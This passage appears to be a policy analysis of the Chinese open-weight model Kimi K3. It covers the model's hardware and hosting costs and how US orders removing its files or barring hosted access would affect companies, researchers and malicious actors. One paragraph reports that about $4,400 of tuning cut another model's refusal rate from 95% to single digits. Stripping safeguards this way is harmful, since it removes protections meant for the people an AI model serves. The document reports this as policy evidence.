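If each of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes 4 bits, the size of the file, the time to copy it at 1 gigabit per second and the number of 80-gigabyte chips needed to hold it are:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 terabytes

1.4 terabytes × 8 ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 11,200 seconds, or about 3 hours

1,400 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per chip = 17.5, so at least 18 chips

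The actual files are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, because the format stores extra scaling numbers and some parts of the model presumably use more than 4 bits. That raises the minimum to 20 chips. Twenty data-centre chips cost several hundred thousand dollars, while a disk large enough for the files costs a few hundred.

Those chips would have no memory left for the text the model is working on. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page reported running K3 on 16 Nvidia H200s with 141 gigabytes of memory each. The system produced about 17 tokens a second for one person and 147 a second for 54 simultaneous requests.

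That system would cost about $35,000 a month at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. Running constantly at 147 tokens a second, it would produce about 386 million tokens a month, which would cost about $5,800 at Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens. The comparison is rough because it leaves out charges for input and the user had not reached the system's limit. But a professional host with newer chips can spread the cost over thousands of customers, which a single company usually can't do.

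DeepSeek released versions of its R1 model as small as 1.5 billion parameters, which a home computer could run, but Moonshot AI published no similar small versions of K3. Just holding the full model in memory would take about 25 Mac minis with 64 gigabytes each. Vast.ai, a marketplace for rented chips, offers the model on eight B300 chips, along with copies compressed to 1 or 2 bits per parameter that fit on a single machine. Compression that severe usually makes a model less accurate.

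Most people therefore use a host. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) lists the inference companies that supported K3 on release day. Fireworks, Together AI, Baseten and DigitalOcean are American, and Nebius is Dutch. NVIDIA added a hosted trial on 20 August. Unlike a torrent, these companies have offices, bank accounts and lawyers in places where a US order has force. The United States had roughly three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance in 2025, according to Epoch AI data cited in Gomes.

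### Removing the file or barring the service

Suppose that one order makes US hosts remove the K3 file, and another stops US cloud companies from selling access to the running model. The likely effects differ a good deal by user:

| User | US hosts remove the file | US clouds stop serving the model |
|---|---|---|
| US company | Small: existing copies still work and paid access continues | Large: must rent chips and run K3 itself, or switch models |
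| Foreign company | Very small: can download from ModelScope | Moderate: must move to Moonshot or another foreign host |
| Researcher | Moderate for small models, slight for K3 | Large for K3, slight for small models |
| Capable malicious actor | A delay of hours | Slight: would run a private copy anyway |

A US company that buys access to K3 from Fireworks would barely be affected if the public file disappeared, because Fireworks already has a copy. If Fireworks had to stop selling access, the company would need another model within days. DoorDash's evidence suggests that most firms could switch quickly, though a few would find it hard.

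The second order would have a large gap unless it also covered rented chips. A customer can rent bare machines from Amazon and load K3 onto them, and Amazon may not know which model is running. To close that gap, the government would have to make cloud companies inspect their customers' work, which would be intrusive for everyone and easy to defeat by renaming the model. K3's licence requires no separate agreement from a company that only uses the model internally, so a large firm could run K3 on rented machines without contacting Moonshot.

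A foreign company could choose other hosts, but there probably wouldn't be enough of them at first. Losing the American hosts would further strain Moonshot's limited capacity. Prices would rise, and some customers would send their data to Beijing instead of to a data centre in Virginia, which is hard to reconcile with the security reasons for restricting the model.

For researchers, the size of the model matters most. They need only the file to study a small Qwen model on a university computer, but they usually need a paid service to compare K3 with its rivals, since few university departments can spare 16 H200s.

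Neither order would do much to stop a capable hacking group, which could download the weights from China in an afternoon and has good reason to avoid commercial hosts, since they can record prompts and close accounts. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. Bot Mutiny cites an estimate in the House report that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The orders would do more to hinder a less skilled criminal who depends on a hosted service, at least until another host accepted them as a customer.

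### Version checks, scanning and visibility

Hugging Face stores files, records every version, and keeps a digital fingerprint of each large file so that users can check that a copy is complete and unaltered. It also scans uploads for malicious code, counts downloads, and links derivatives to their original models. The download counts and links are how outsiders know as much as they do about Chinese models.

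The checks matter particularly for K3 because the standard instructions on Moonshot AI's page make the user's computer run code that comes with the weights. Someone who followed them with a copy from an unknown mirror could install malware along with the model. Torrent software confirms that the download matches what the torrent's creator shared, but not that the creator left the original files unaltered. An order meant to protect Americans from hidden flaws in Chinese models could therefore expose some Americans to tampered copies.

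Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards channels that nobody can monitor. One piece of evidence is a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. The survey covered public AI tools in general, so it doesn't show how many K3 users would turn to torrents. Most would probably switch to another model. Those who kept using K3 would be harder to count, and harder to warn if somebody found a dangerous flaw in it.

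If the order allowed it, a host such as Hugging Face could limit some of this damage by removing K3's weights but keeping the page with the original files' fingerprints and any security warnings. People who already had the model, or got it elsewhere, could still check what they were running.
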